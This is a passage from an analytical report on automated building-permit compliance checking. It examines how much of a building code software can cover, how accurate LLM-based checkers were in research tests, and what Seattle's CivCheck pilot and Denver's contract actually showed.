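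Zhang and El-Gohary's software measured the length and nesting of each sentence's phrases and recorded whether the sentence contained a measurable attribute, a quantity, a restriction or a reference. It then grouped the sentences into 12 types and scored each type for how easily software could process it. The researchers tested the scores by running 60 sentences through a program that extracts the parts of a requirement. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the program scored at least 0.96 on the types they rated easiest and 0.76 to 0.80 on those they rated hardest, so the scores predicted how well software of that period could process a sentence.

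The scores are a weaker guide to whether software can check a building. The fire-test clause scores moderately high because its wording is simple, even though the evidence comes from a laboratory. The corridor clause scores low because it is long, but a programmer could express it in a few lines. Sentences that mainly refer to other sections or standards make up 10.8 percentage points of the 32.6%. The total is also sensitive to the cut-off. Two types of sentence both score 0.40, but one is labelled "moderately high" and the other "moderately low". Including the second would raise the total to 43.8%.

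In Zhang and El-Gohary's analysis of the same data, Solibri's model checker can represent the two simplest types of quantitative sentence and some sentences in two harder types. Those four types make up 26.1% of the International Building Code, so Solibri could cover at most that share. A research system that handled all six quantitative types would cover 33.9%.

Together, the studies suggest that software of that period could check between a seventh and a half of a rulebook, with about a third as a reasonable middle figure. These figures are shares of clauses and can't be converted into either of the other percentages. Seattle found that software could check many of the compliance rules that applicants most often break, although the city's codes contain thousands of requirements.

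### Have LLMs changed the estimates?

All five estimates predate the current LLMs. *ARCHER* (July 2026) tests ten rules and gives no new estimate of the percentage of a whole code that can be checked automatically. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026), like Shi and colleagues, still treats translating the rules as the main bottleneck.

The grammar-based estimates are probably too low for current LLMs. Zhang and El-Gohary rated 28.5% of sentences as low or very low in computability, largely because of long, nested phrases and references. LLMs handle such sentences much better than the programs of 2021 did, and they can look up a referenced section. They should help less with the other obstacles. An LLM can't supply a fire-test result that the applicant left out, and it has no more authority than older software to waive a survey.

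An LLM will readily give a verdict on a performance requirement, such as a rule that a door must suit its use. A vendor could then include the rule in its coverage figure, but nobody could measure how often the verdicts were right unless reviewers first agreed on the answers. It is more defensible to have the LLM collect the relevant facts, such as the room's purpose and the door's width, and leave the verdict to the reviewer.

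Anand and colleagues use LLM agents to write the checking code, but their method still depends on expert work. For each rule, building experts first write a "Rule Interpretation", a plain-language document that explains the rule's logic without saying how to compute it. They also label parts of two building models with the correct result. The agents then write a Python program, run it on the first model, compare its results with the experts' labels and revise it, for up to 30 rounds. The second model is for the final test. Feedback from the labels can expose a program that runs without errors but checks the wrong thing, provided the labelled model includes a case where the mistake changes the result.

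The computing is cheap. Even the most expensive arrangement cost an average of $6.19 per rule, so 2,000 rules would cost about $12,400. Labelling building parts would take much more of the experts' time. The ten rules needed 515 labelled parts, and at the same rate 2,000 rules would need about 100,000. A city could label fewer parts for simple rules, but it would still need people who know what each rule is supposed to mean.

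### Writing rules for machines

The other way to raise coverage is to change the rules. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the committees that write codes simplify the structure of their documents, use terms consistently and include computer experts as members. The City of Seattle also concludes that simpler codes and processes would be easier to automate.

One approach is to label the legal text. In SMARTcodes, a project of the International Code Council and the company AEC3, people marked the words in a clause according to whether they state the requirement, say where it applies, select particular cases or make an exception. Software then converted the marked text into a format for checking building models. Because the official wording stays the same, labelling can't fix an ambiguous clause, but it does force someone to notice the ambiguity.

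Redrafting goes further, and it helps even without software. If a code specifies exactly when a site needs a survey, applicants can prepare the right documents and different reviewers will give the same answer. While setting up CivCheck, Seattle's staff found that it was sometimes hard to define which cases required which documents. Small builders filing their first application presumably have the same difficulty.

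Replacing a general requirement with a measurable one makes a rule easier to check but less flexible. Suppose a code replaced "doors must meet the requirements for use" with a minimum width of 900 millimetres. Any checker could test that, but the rule would reject a narrower door that is fine for a cupboard and accept a 900-millimetre door on a ward where staff need to push beds through. Adding a separate width for each type of room would fix both cases, but it would make the code longer, and unusual buildings would still raise cases that the drafters had not considered. Seattle notes that there are limits to how far it can simplify codes that deal with life safety.

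A sensible compromise is to offer applicants two routes. They can meet a measurable standard in the code, which automatically satisfies the requirement, or, if their design is unusual, argue to a reviewer that it serves the same purpose. The checker covers only the first route. Applicants building ordinary houses would mostly use that route, probably, so the checker could handle a large share of applications even though much of the code still calls for judgment.

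### Keeping encoded rules up to date

Coverage also declines if nobody keeps the encoded rules up to date. Malsane's (2015) doctoral thesis describes building regulations in the United Kingdom as frequently changing and increasingly complex. Dimyadi et al. (2020) report that frequent changes make rules built into a checker's program code costly to maintain. Their New Zealand project tries to represent the documents that support the national building code as separate computable rules, so that an amendment would require changing the rule file but not the checking program.

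The government, a vendor or the city can maintain the encoded rules. The US Department of Energy maintains COMcheck, which covers the 2024 International Energy Conservation Code, the 2022 edition of ASHRAE 90.1 and various state codes. This works well because many places share the same text, so thousands of local offices don't have to encode the same energy rules, and everyone benefits when the department corrects a mistake.

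Local amendments weaken that advantage. Wan and colleagues list differing code editions and local changes among the remaining obstacles to automated review. If a vendor serves 20 cities and each has changed 30 of the encoded rules, it must keep 600 local versions current. Vendors have a commercial reason to do this well, but a city can't check their work without seeing the rule code.

A city can limit the risk by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to publish the edition and date of each encoded rule, and to switch a rule to "not checked" from the day an amendment takes effect until the new version is ready. Where applications are judged under the rules in force when they were filed, the vendor also has to keep the old version running for earlier applications. With labelled test cases like those in *ARCHER*, an official could update the expected results after an amendment and rerun the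 tests without reading any code.

### Why "not checked" needs its own result

Anand and colleagues use three results besides pass and fail. "Alert" means that the model is missing something required for the check. "Manual check" is for cases that can't be decided from geometry, such as an oddly shaped staircase. "Not applicable" means that the rule exempts that part of the building. A "not applicable" result needs as much scrutiny as a pass, because wrongly exempting a staircase hides any violation in it, just as wrongly passing it would.

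A checker can also overlook part of a building entirely. Suppose experts assess ten staircases, and the software finds eight of them and judges all eight correctly. Its verdicts are 100% accurate, but two staircases have no verdict. Anand and colleagues therefore measure "union accuracy":

union accuracy = parts with the same result from both ÷ parts with a result from either

Here it is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. So a rule can count as tested even if some of the places where it applies have not been checked.

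None of the five results applies to a rule that nobody encoded. Tool A in the invented example tests 60 of the 300 rules that apply to a house. Once an applicant has corrected her plans, the report might show only 60 green checks, although 80% of the rules remain untested. A report that read "60 met, 0 violated, 240 not checked" would give a very different impression. Seattle's pilot report recommends training and web pages that explain what the tool can't screen and what a "pass" means.

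A report can show that the software checked 60 of 300 applicable rules only if someone knows that 300 apply. A vendor that has encoded only 60 may never have listed the rest. Until a city has a full list, it can at least name the subjects the software leaves out, such as structure, wiring or energy, next to the passed checks in its reports.

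## How accurate are checkers in research tests?

A research test can score a checker on translating a rule, on extracting facts from a submission or on reaching the right verdict. A checker's high score on one doesn't mean it will score well on the others. Some papers measure only whether the software runs.

Two papers from 2026 cover extraction and verdicts. *AECV-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models read architectural drawings. *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance Using Computer Vision* (Nawari and Lawal, 2026) tests a checker for Florida's roof rules. The table compares both with three papers on LLM checkers for building rules.

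| Study | What the researchers scored | Test material | How they marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Translation | 68 Singapore rules | Similarity to code written by experts |
| Madireddy and colleagues, 2025 | Whether generated code runs | 5 US rules | The script ran or stopped with an error |
| *AECV-Bench*, 2026 | Extraction | 120 floor plans, 192 questions about drawings | Exact counts, and an LLM judge for the questions, with people settling unclear cases |
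| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | One calculated limit | 1 question about lighting | Comparison with the correct allowance |
| Nawari and Lawal, 2026 | Verdicts | 15 Florida roof projects, 60 decisions | Labels from an architect and a structural engineer |

### Scores for translating rules

Shi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 664 rules paired with experts' code outlines, then tested it on 68 more. One of their measures is the overlap between the functions in the model's outline and those in the experts' outline. If the experts' outline contains functions A, B and C and the model's contains A, B and D, two of the four functions match, so the overlap is 50%. To match, a function must have the same name and the same place in the code.

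The trained model averaged an overlap of 29%. Five general LLMs, which saw one or two similar examples with each rule, did worse, including GLM-4.7 at 13%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 8% and GPT-5.2 at 5%. Shi and colleagues conclude that such models need further training for specialized compliance work.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the measure penalizes correct code when its names differ from the experts'. In one example, the trained model wrote a function called "CheckRuleWidth" that does the same job as the experts' "GetLinkwayWidth". Mistral had 664 examples from which to learn the project's naming habits, and some test rules shared their text or their expert code with rules in the training set. Mistral's lead was small on another measure, the number of edits needed to turn a model's outline into the experts' outline. It needed an average of 22.2 edits, compared with 23.7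 for GLM-4.7.

Human experts also translate rules differently from one another. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xue and Zhang in which experts' translations of building rules into logic overlapped by only about 37%. A rule can have several good translations, so similarity to one of them is a poor test of correctness. A better test would be to run the finished code on buildings with known answers, as Anand and colleagues do and Shi and colleagues suggest for future work.

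The scores in Madireddy and colleagues need even more care, because they mainly measure how much debugging the models' scripts needed. The study compared eight LLMs on five rules, and the average "success rate", the share of attempts that produced a running script, ranged from 0% to 76.7%. ChatGPT 4.0 eventually produced a running script for all five rules, but its average was 13.2%. Its script for exit doors ran only after six corrections, so it scored one in seven, or 14.3%, on that rule. Grok had the highest average because three of its scripts ran at the first attempt. The models tested are now old.

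### Scores for reading drawings

AI models read the text on a drawing much better than they recognize its symbols. In *AECV-Bench*, the best models answered up to 95% of text-based questions correctly, but accuracy in counting doors and windows was often only 40% to 55%. A count had to be exactly right, so a model that found 19 of 20 windows got no credit for that plan. This strict scoring explains only part of the low accuracy, because the counts were often off by a large percentage.

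So a checker might read one door's width correctly from its label but miss another door, which is then never checked. The benchmark dates from January 2026, and newer models may well do better. A city could test this by asking a vendor to count the doors on 50 of the city's recent plans.

Nawari and Lawal trained two image-recognition models to find beams, roof sheathing, fasteners and other parts on Florida roof drawings. They used 120 drawings for training and kept 15 for the final test. The better model found 88% of the labelled parts, and 91% of the parts it reported were real. It was less reliable on fasteners, underlayment (the layer beneath the roof covering) and roof connections than on beams and walls. This weakness matters in Florida, which has demanding hurricane rules, because fasteners and connections help hold a roof down in high wind. After finding a fastener, the software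 still has to read its size and spacing.

Wan and colleagues show that their system can extract building data, but they don't measure how accurately it does so. The system reads the area of one ceiling, 110.41 square metres, from a building model and turns a lighting schedule into a table. They also compare several LLMs and conclude that GPT-4o offers the best balance of efficiency and stability, but they measure only response time and output length on two questions, not how many answers were right. Their single lighting question is also too few to calculate an error rate.

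### The Florida roof test

Nawari and Lawal come closest to testing verdicts on real submissions. They took 15 roof projects that they had not used to develop the system and divided each into four categories: framing, sheathing, connections, and covering with its edge details. A licensed architect and a structural engineer, neither of whom had helped build the system, reviewed the drawings and chose the correct labels from "compliant", "requires review" and "non-compliant".

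The experts labelled 15 of the 60 decisions "compliant", 45 "requires review" and none "non-compliant". The first row of the next table shows the score of an imaginary program that ignores the drawings and always answers "requires review".

| Model | Correct decisions | Wrongly "compliant" | Wrongly "requires review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "requires review" | 45 (75%) | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47 (78.3%) | 0 | 13 |
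| GPT-5 | 55 (91.7%) | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 58 (96.7%) | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

All 60 of GPT-5.4's decisions matched the experts' labels. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 97%, because the researchers also took off marks where the model's explanations and code citations differed from the reference wording.

GPT-4.1 nano's 78.3% is unimpressive compared with the first row, because the model answered "requires review" 58 times out of 60 and so did hardly any sorting. Its results also reveal a weakness in the test. All four models scored 100% on connections and on covering, which together account for 30 decisions. Since GPT-4.1 nano answered "compliant" only twice and still got all 30 right, the correct answer to at least 28 of them must have been "requires review". The imaginary program would therefore have scored at least 93% on those two categories. Nawari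 and Lawal suspect that the perfect scores reflect a lack of difficult cases.

GPT-5's five errors are the most worrying in the table. In each case, the model cleared sheathing that the experts thought needed a closer look. These errors make up 11% of the 45 items that needed review and a third of the model's sheathing verdicts. GPT-5 also scored in the mid-90s out of 100 for giving stable labels when the researchers repeated or reworded the input. Repeat runs are useful, but they expose only errors that vary between runs, so a model that misjudged sheathing every time would look perfectly stable.

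These results don't give a miss rate, because the experts had not confirmed a violation in any of the 45 items. For the same reason, GPT-5's errors are close to false passes but not quite the same. Nawari and Lawal acknowledge the lack of non-compliant drawings and describe their findings as evidence of feasibility, not of a system ready for permitting. Elsewhere, they write that the two leading models are reliable enough to use with only spot checks by a person. The test can't support that claim, because it contains no confirmed violation that a spot check might have missed.

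The sample is also too small to rank the better models. The paper treats the gap between GPT-5 and Mistral Small 3.1 as too large for chance, but the difference is only three decisions. The two models made a total of seven errors, all on different decisions. If two equally reliable models shared seven errors at random, the split would be five to two or more uneven about 45% of the time. GPT-5.4's true error rate is also uncertain, despite its perfect score. A model that wrongly cleared 6.4% of the items needing review would still make no mistakes on 45 of them about one time in 20.

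The paper's measures also don't independently support one another, because the researchers counted each wrong label as both a false positive and a false negative. As a result, precision (usually the share of reported problems that are real), recall (usually the share of real problems that the software reports) and their combination, the F1 score, all equal plain accuracy. For Mistral Small 3.1, each is 58 ÷ 60.

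The results for an older system, SNACC, are more informative for a building official because they separate false passes from false fails. SNACC, which Jiansong Zhang and Nora El-Gohary described in 2017, translated rules with language-processing software and then applied them to a building model. According to Shi and colleagues, it had 98.7% recall and 87.6% precision in detecting violations of one chapter of the 2009 International Building Code. It therefore missed 1.3% of the violations, and about one in eight of the violations it reported was false. The test was narrow, and these figures don't show how accurate today's LLMs are.

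### Finding enough violations to test

The lack of violations in the Florida test is partly a practical problem. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 5% of violations, researchers must test it on at least 59 violations, and it must catch every one. If it misses any, they need more. In the invented city from the first section, where applicants broke the rule in 4% of checks, finding 59 violations would take about 1,500 checks, each with an answer confirmed by experts.

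Researchers can shorten the work by planting violations in compliant drawings, because they then know exactly what the checker should find. But they may plant mistakes that are easy to describe, such as a 30-inch door where the rule calls for 36 inches. An applicant's real mistake might be a missing note on one sheet that makes a detail on another sheet ambiguous. Nawari and Lawal decided against planting violations for this reason and propose collecting non-compliant drawings whose deficiencies reviewers have verified.

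Permit offices already have such drawings. Every application that a reviewer sent back for correction contains at least one alleged violation, and the corrected version shows how the applicant fixed it. A second expert would have to confirm the violations, and someone would have to search for any the first reviewer missed. Without that search, the test would contain only the mistakes that people find easily, and a checker might do well on it while missing the violations that people miss.

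### How errors add up along the chain

Nawari and Lawal scored drawing recognition and compliance reasoning separately, so the verdict scores don't include the effect of parts that the image software failed to find. A complete checker needs each step to work. If the errors in different steps are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, the chance that every step is right is the product of the separate chances:

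chance that all steps are right = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a checker has an 88% chance of finding the relevant part of a drawing, a 95% chance of reading its label correctly and a 97% chance of judging the rule correctly from the right facts. The chance of getting all three steps right is 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.81, so about one check in five contains an error even though each score looks good separately. The three figures resemble scores from the Florida test and *AECV-Bench*, but those scores come from different systems and tasks, so 81% is an illustration, not an estimate for any product.

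Checking many rules takes more than one fact. To calculate lot coverage for the Seattle house with a detached garage, software must read the length and width of the house, the garage and the lot. If it reads each of the six measurements correctly 95% of the time, it gets all six right 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

Real errors are often not independent. A blurred scan makes the software more likely both to overlook a door and to misread the label beside it. When errors cluster in the same checks, more checks have no errors at all. In the three-step example, the chance that all three steps succeed could be as high as 88%, if the later steps fail only where the first has already failed, or as low as 80% (100 − 12 − 5 − 3), if no two steps ever fail together.

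A mistake in an intermediate step doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. If the software reads a 20-inch-high deck as 22 inches, it still correctly leaves the deck out of the covered area, because Seattle's limit is 36 inches. Mistakes matter most for designs close to a limit. Small builders on tight lots tend to produce such designs, so a test made up mostly of large lots would make a checker look more accurate than it is.

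The same multiplication applies to a whole submission. If a checker gives the right verdict on 97% of rules and an application involves 20 rules, the chance of an error-free report is 54% (0.97²⁰). At 81% per rule, it falls to 1.5%. The remaining reports would give the applicant or reviewer at least one wrong verdict, but these errors include false fails as well as false passes, so the figures don't measure how many unsafe houses would pass the check.

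The Florida results make it possible to compare this prediction with real data, because each project had four decisions.

| Model | Decisions right | Predicted share of projects with all four right | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.3% | 38% | 13% (2 of 15) |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 71% | 67% (10 of 15) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 96.7% | 87% | 87% (13 of 15) |

The prediction works well for the two better models but is far too optimistic for GPT-4.1 nano, which made 13 errors on 13 different projects. Twelve of those errors concerned framing. A checker that repeatedly gets one common rule wrong can therefore put an error in almost every report while its average accuracy remains tolerable. Vendors should give accuracy for each rule as well as the average, so that a city can turn off the automated check for an unreliable rule and leave it to a reviewer.

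### How far human reviewers agree

A checker that misses violations might still do better than the people who check plans now. In the AutoCodes project, which Fiatech and the International Code Council supported, the project team sent the same 137 sheets of plans for a Target store to 13 local jurisdictions across the United States. According to *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, one jurisdiction flagged a single issue, another flagged 43, and the other counts were scattered in between.

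The team asked the officials to review only access and exits, which the International Code Council's *Code Council, Fiatech Partner to Complete First Phase of Automated Code Checking* (2012) identifies as chapters 10 and 11 of the 2009 International Building Code. Committee member Bill Gould said in ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours* that the project began with these rules because they mostly concern clearances and geometry, with objective values. Reviewers would presumably disagree even more about rules that call for judgment.

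If the first office's single issue was also among the second office's 43, the two offices agreed on 2.3% of the issues; otherwise, they agreed on none. The first office missed 98% of the violations if all 43 were real, while the second made 42 unnecessary demands if only one was. The published accounts don't list confirmed violations, so it's unclear which office was more accurate. The counts may also exaggerate the difference, since one official might write a single comment about ten doors and another might write ten.

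The people who reported this result had reasons to want automation. Target had complained that erratic reviews were delaying its stores, and Gould worked in marketing for an industry partner on the project. But the International Code Council, whose members include the officials who were tested, also concluded that "Review inconsistency is the norm, not the exception". The project had planned to run software on the 3D model of the same store and compare its findings with the human reviews. ENR reports that the team scaled back this comparison because the human results were too erratic to serve as a baseline. AutoCodes therefore shows that human reviewers can be very inconsistent, but not that software is more accurate.

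Such disagreement affects any test that uses one official's review as the answer key. Suppose a plan contains ten real violations, of which the official finds six and a checker finds eight, including five of the official's six. Scored against the official's review, the checker missed one of six violations and raised three false alarms. In fact, it missed two of the ten and raised no false alarms, while the official missed four. In a fair test, at least two reviewers would mark the same plans without seeing each other's work or the checker's report, then settle every difference by consulting the code. This would give a miss rate for the reviewers as well as the software.

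## What happened when cities tried checkers on real permit applications?

From March to October 2025, Seattle tried out CivCheck, the pre-check that Honolulu and Toronto now use. In its pilot report, published in June 2026, the city gives both counts and percentages, so outsiders can work out what the percentages mean.

The trial covered townhouses, single-family houses and backyard cottages, which fall under a simpler code than larger buildings. CivCheck's employees loaded real applications into the software, where AI read the documents and fixed logic applied the rules. About 40 city employees could see the results, and at least 14 helped check them. No applicant used the tool to prepare a submission.

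### The intake test

For the first test, the city chose 29 applications that had recently passed intake screening, where staff mainly check whether an application is complete. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting earlier versions of these applications. CivCheck's employees set up 34 checks, such as whether forms were signed and whether the site plan had a scale, and ran the original applications through them.

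| Staff's reason for rejection | Number | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a configured check, and CivCheck caught it | 48 | 53% |
| Covered by a configured check, but CivCheck missed it | 7 | 8% |
| Not covered by any configured check | 35 | 39% |

The city's headline figure of 87% measures how well the configured checks worked: CivCheck caught 48 of the 55 reasons for sending files back that they covered. An applicant would care more about the 53% it caught of all 90 reasons, because she has to fix every problem before her file gets through. If all 29 applicants had corrected everything CivCheck flagged, staff would still have had 42 reasons to send files back. The checks didn't cover 35 of those, so even if the configured checks had worked perfectly, they would have caught only seven more.

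CivCheck also asked for a topographic survey, a map of the ground's height and slopes, in four cases where staff had used their discretion to waive it. The rules normally required one in all four. For the existing basement described earlier, staff consulted the city's geotechnical team, which deals with soil and slopes, before waiving the survey.

The city reports only these four unnecessary flags out of 52, or about one in 13, but they fell on four different applications, or one in seven. An applicant who doesn't know that staff might waive the survey could pay for one she doesn't need. The city suggests further tuning, or letting applications proceed when they pass most of the checks. The second suggestion deals with the problem more directly because it leaves the exception to staff. One architect the city interviewed wanted "access to a person that can help us override in unique cases".

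The small number of extra flags is also weak evidence that staff did not often overlook missing documents. If they had, CivCheck would probably have caught some of those oversights, and the city mentions none.

### The plan review test

The second test examined the content of the designs in 57 applications that were still in plan review. CivCheck had 67 compliance checks for them, from lot coverage and building height to handrails and smoke alarms. City reviewers did their normal zoning and structural reviews before looking at CivCheck's verdicts.

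This produced 1,262 checks, or about 22 per application. Running all 67 checks on every application would have produced 3,819. The city doesn't give a reason for the difference, but most of it may be because many of the 67, such as those for garages, ramps and lofts, don't apply to every house.

| CivCheck's verdict compared with the reviewer's | Share of all checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
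| They agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| CivCheck passed it, the reviewer required a correction (false pass) | 6.4% | 81 |
| CivCheck failed it, the reviewer approved it (false fail) | 1.9% | 24 |

The city calls the 6.4% a "false positive rate". Statisticians normally calculate that rate as a share of one kind of case, here the real violations, but the city divided by all 1,262 checks. The 6.4% is therefore not the share of violations that CivCheck missed, and the trial does not show that CivCheck catches about 94% of them.

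The city does not give the number of real violations among the 1,262 checks, so the miss rate can't be calculated directly. The next table shows what it would be for three possible totals. The last column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical program that passes everything.

| Real violations | Caught | Missed | Miss rate | Accuracy of passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 81 | 81% | 92.1% |
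| 200 | 119 | 81 | 41% | 84.2% |
| 400 | 319 | 81 | 20% | 68.3% |

CivCheck made about 105 errors, while the imaginary program makes one error for each violation. CivCheck was therefore more accurate only if there were more than about 105 violations.

An appendix to the pilot report gives some indication of the real total. It lists the most common errors in a sample of applications, with the number of times each occurred and the percentage of applications affected. Maximum lot coverage leads the zoning list with nine errors, affecting 75% of applications, which implies a sample of 12. Missing or faulty smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms lead the structural list with eight errors each, affecting 44%, which implies a sample of 18. Excluding eight errors about trees, which none of the 67 checks covered, the two lists total 111 errors.

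If those 111 errors occurred within the 1,262 checks, the miss rate was at most 73% (81 ÷ 111). If the rest of the 57 applications contained errors at the same rate, there were about 420 errors in total, and the miss rate was about 19%. The city doesn't explain how it chose the sample, and it may have picked applications with many errors. The tool could therefore catch anywhere from just over a quarter of violations to about four in five.

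The City of Seattle's website describes CivCheck's completeness checks as 87% accurate and its compliance checks as 92% accurate. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyer's Guide* (2026) repeats both figures for officials choosing a product. The figures measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that CivCheck is better at compliance. The 87% is the share of covered errors that it caught, while the 92% is the share of all verdicts that matched, including the many easy ones where the design complied. CivCheck was probably better at completeness, because the compliance checks could have caught 87% of violations only if there were about 640 violations, or half of all the checks.

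The reviewers had found all 81 false passes, so none of them endangered anyone. But false passes limit how much a pre-check can save. They averaged 1.4 per application, so a typical applicant who had corrected everything CivCheck flagged would still have received at least one correction on a rule CivCheck had marked as met.

The 91.7% average is hard to apply to future applications because CivCheck adjusted its checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations. The results improved, so the average includes early mistakes that CivCheck has since fixed, which makes the tool look worse than its final version. But the later results may overstate the tool's accuracy if the adjustments suited these particular applications. Testing the final version on a new set of applications would have shown whether they did.

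The other feature is that CivCheck's zoning checks used the 2025 Seattle Municipal Code. The city changed its lot coverage limits in January 2026, five months before it published the results. The lot coverage check, which applicants failed most often, has therefore needed rewriting since the trial, and other checks may have too.

### Silence and shared mistakes

The city's second measure of agreement is reviewers' feedback, which they could send on any verdict that was wrong or unclear. They sent it for 86 of the 1,262 checks (6.8%), and the city treats the lack of feedback on the other 1,176 as "implying agreement".

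A disagreement rate of 8.3% means about 105 disagreements, but reviewers commented on only 86 checks. If both figures cover the same checks, reviewers disagreed with at least 19 verdicts without commenting on them. The number is higher if some of the comments only asked for clarification.

Those 19 verdicts are a small share of the 1,176, and the 91.7% figure already counts them as errors. But the discrepancy shows that reviewers who didn't respond to a verdict didn't always agree with it. They might have been busy or never looked at it. The city also doesn't explain how it recorded a final decision when nobody clicked "approve" or "needs correction". If the software counted an untouched verdict as agreement, the 91.7% partly depends on how often reviewers clicked a button.

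Neither measure counts violations that both CivCheck and the reviewer missed, because the two appear to agree. Suppose the reviewers knew of 200 violations and both they and CivCheck missed another 30. CivCheck's real miss rate would then be 48% (111 of 230) instead of 41%, while the published agreement rate would remain 91.7%. CivCheck and the reviewers probably did miss some of the same violations, given how widely the 13 offices in the AutoCodes test differed on one set of plans.

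Seattle sensibly had its reviewers finish their own review before they saw CivCheck's verdicts, so the tool couldn't influence that review. If a second reviewer had independently checked even ten of the 57 applications, the city would have had a rough idea of how many violations the first reviewer missed.

### How much time would it save?

The results above were measured, but the city's reported time savings come from a model of what would have happened if applicants had used the tool and fixed every error it found. The model has a narrow scenario and a broad one.

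| | Actual | Narrow scenario | Broad scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to pass intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average rounds of intake review | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days to pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Median rounds of plan review | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The narrow scenario for intake has the firmest basis. The city worked out how long the same 29 applications would have taken without the errors that CivCheck caught. Avoiding those errors would have saved about 25 days, nearly half the time at intake.

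In its summary, the city instead highlights a saving of up to 46 days. This figure comes from the broad scenario, which assumes that the tool checks everything staff look for at intake and that the applicant submits a perfect file. Neither assumption held in the trial. Even if CivCheck covered every requirement, it would still miss some errors. The 29 applications had an average of three rejection reasons. If the tool caught each reason with a probability of 87%, independently of the others, it would catch all three in only 66% of cases (0.87³), and the remaining applicants would need another round.

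The plan review estimates depend even less on how CivCheck performed. The city took its records of similar projects from the previous 12 months and removed reviews from each: one zoning review and one structural review in the narrow scenario, and a whole round in the broad one. The trial did not show that 67 checks would be enough to make those reviews unnecessary in either scenario, and the city describes the broad scenario as an assumption.

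Plan review is also harder to speed up because about six teams work on an application at the same time. If zoning takes three weeks and drainage takes five, a pre-check that cuts zoning to one week still leaves the applicant waiting five weeks. The narrow scenario shows this effect, with the removal of two reviews saving only 15 of 161 days.

Of the 13 reviewers who answered a survey, 11 agreed that CivCheck helps applicants submit more complete and compliant applications, but only seven thought it would reduce the number of review rounds, and three doubted it would speed up approvals. Some said the software was clunky and failed to recognize text in images. In a focus group, participants said the tool would have little effect if it flagged only minor issues that applicants usually resolve anyway.

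The city also interviewed 20 outsiders, most of them architects, developers and designers. They liked the idea of early feedback, but the demonstration they saw didn't run the AI and left out the compliance checks. The interviews are therefore useful only for learning what applicants want. Nearly all the outsiders had little patience for errors and thought that making the tool optional would ease their concerns. Several noticed that they would be asked to confirm that the AI had found the right items on their drawings, which applicants don't do now. CivCheck's employees loaded the files for the trial, so the city has no measurement of how long this confirmation would take applicants.

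The city recommends a live, opt-in pilot limited to completeness checks at intake. The pilot would leave out the checks with higher published accuracy, but the choice makes sense because intake has far fewer requirements than the thousands in plan review, and a tool could plausibly cover most of the intake requirements. The city also warns that automated compliance checks require "careful expectation-setting for applicants", who might mistake a pass for an approval.

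If applicants volunteer for that pilot, their results will be hard to compare with everyone else's, as they were in Honolulu. The city could avoid this by offering the tool to a random half of those who ask for it.

### Denver buys the same tool

Denver went straight to a five-year contract for CivCheck, which the city council approved in March 2026 for about $4.6 million, Sequeira reports. Robert Peek, who directs systems performance at the Denver Permitting Office, had recommended the tool to a council committee. According to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*, he told its members "this isn't experimental" and cited results elsewhere that included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations", up to 70% less reviewer time, and intake in under 10 minutes instead of about 30.

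The article names Honolulu, Vancouver, New York City and Seattle as users of similar tools. Seattle had only completed its trial, and none of its results came close to 99%. Even the share of checks on which reviewers made no comment was 93%. Peek may have been referring to another city's figures, or to results from after the tool was adjusted, but the article doesn't say what "alignment" measures or how many applications the figure covers.

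A checker that agrees with reviewers 99% of the time could also miss a large share of violations. In the invented city from the first section, 4% of checks involved a violation. If the checker disagreed with reviewers on 1% of checks and all of those were false passes, it would miss a quarter of the violations.

Denver's council approved the contract 10 to 1. The dissenter, Flor Alvidrez, cited growing reports of inaccuracy in AI systems that interpret complex rules, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract*. Local architects had also told her that current tools might not handle the full complexity of building codes and individual sites. Seattle's results support the concern about coverage but are less clear on accuracy. Peek agreed that Denver would have to start small and add modules over the life of the contract.

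Another council member, Sarah Parady, asked the city to check after a year whether the tool was delivering the promised benefits, since the money could otherwise pay for staff. Denver's planning department had just gone from 310 budgeted positions to 251. Peek told the committee that saving even 5 to 10 minutes per application would be "huge". The city receives close to 1,000 applications a month, so saving 10 minutes on each would free about 167 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a month. The contract costs an average of $920,000 a year, or about $77 per application. Quicker intake alone can't justify that price, so the contract would also have to reduce rejected applications and shorten waits for builders.

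Peek's target is to raise the share of applications accepted on the first round from about 37% to 80%. To get there, the tool and its users would have to fix about two thirds of the applications that now fail (43 of every 63). In Seattle, CivCheck caught 53% of the reasons for rejection. At that rate, Denver would reach only about 70% even if every failing application had only one problem, and less if some had several. Denver may configure more checks than Seattle did, and it will probably need to in order to reach 80%.

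Denver can easily track the acceptance rate and knows its starting value, which will help with Parady's review. But the rate could also rise because staff, with 59 fewer colleagues in the department, check each file less carefully. To test for this, the city could have a second employee screen a random sample of accepted applications without seeing CivCheck's report.

### SwiftGov in Florida

Several Florida governments use SwiftGov, which gives a preliminary report to the city's reviewer instead of the applicant. Sabrina Dugan, managing partner of the company that makes it, says in Axios' *How Florida cities are using AI to streamline building permits* (2026) that SwiftGov's reviews of single-family homes are typically at least 90% accurate. She doesn't say what counts as accurate.

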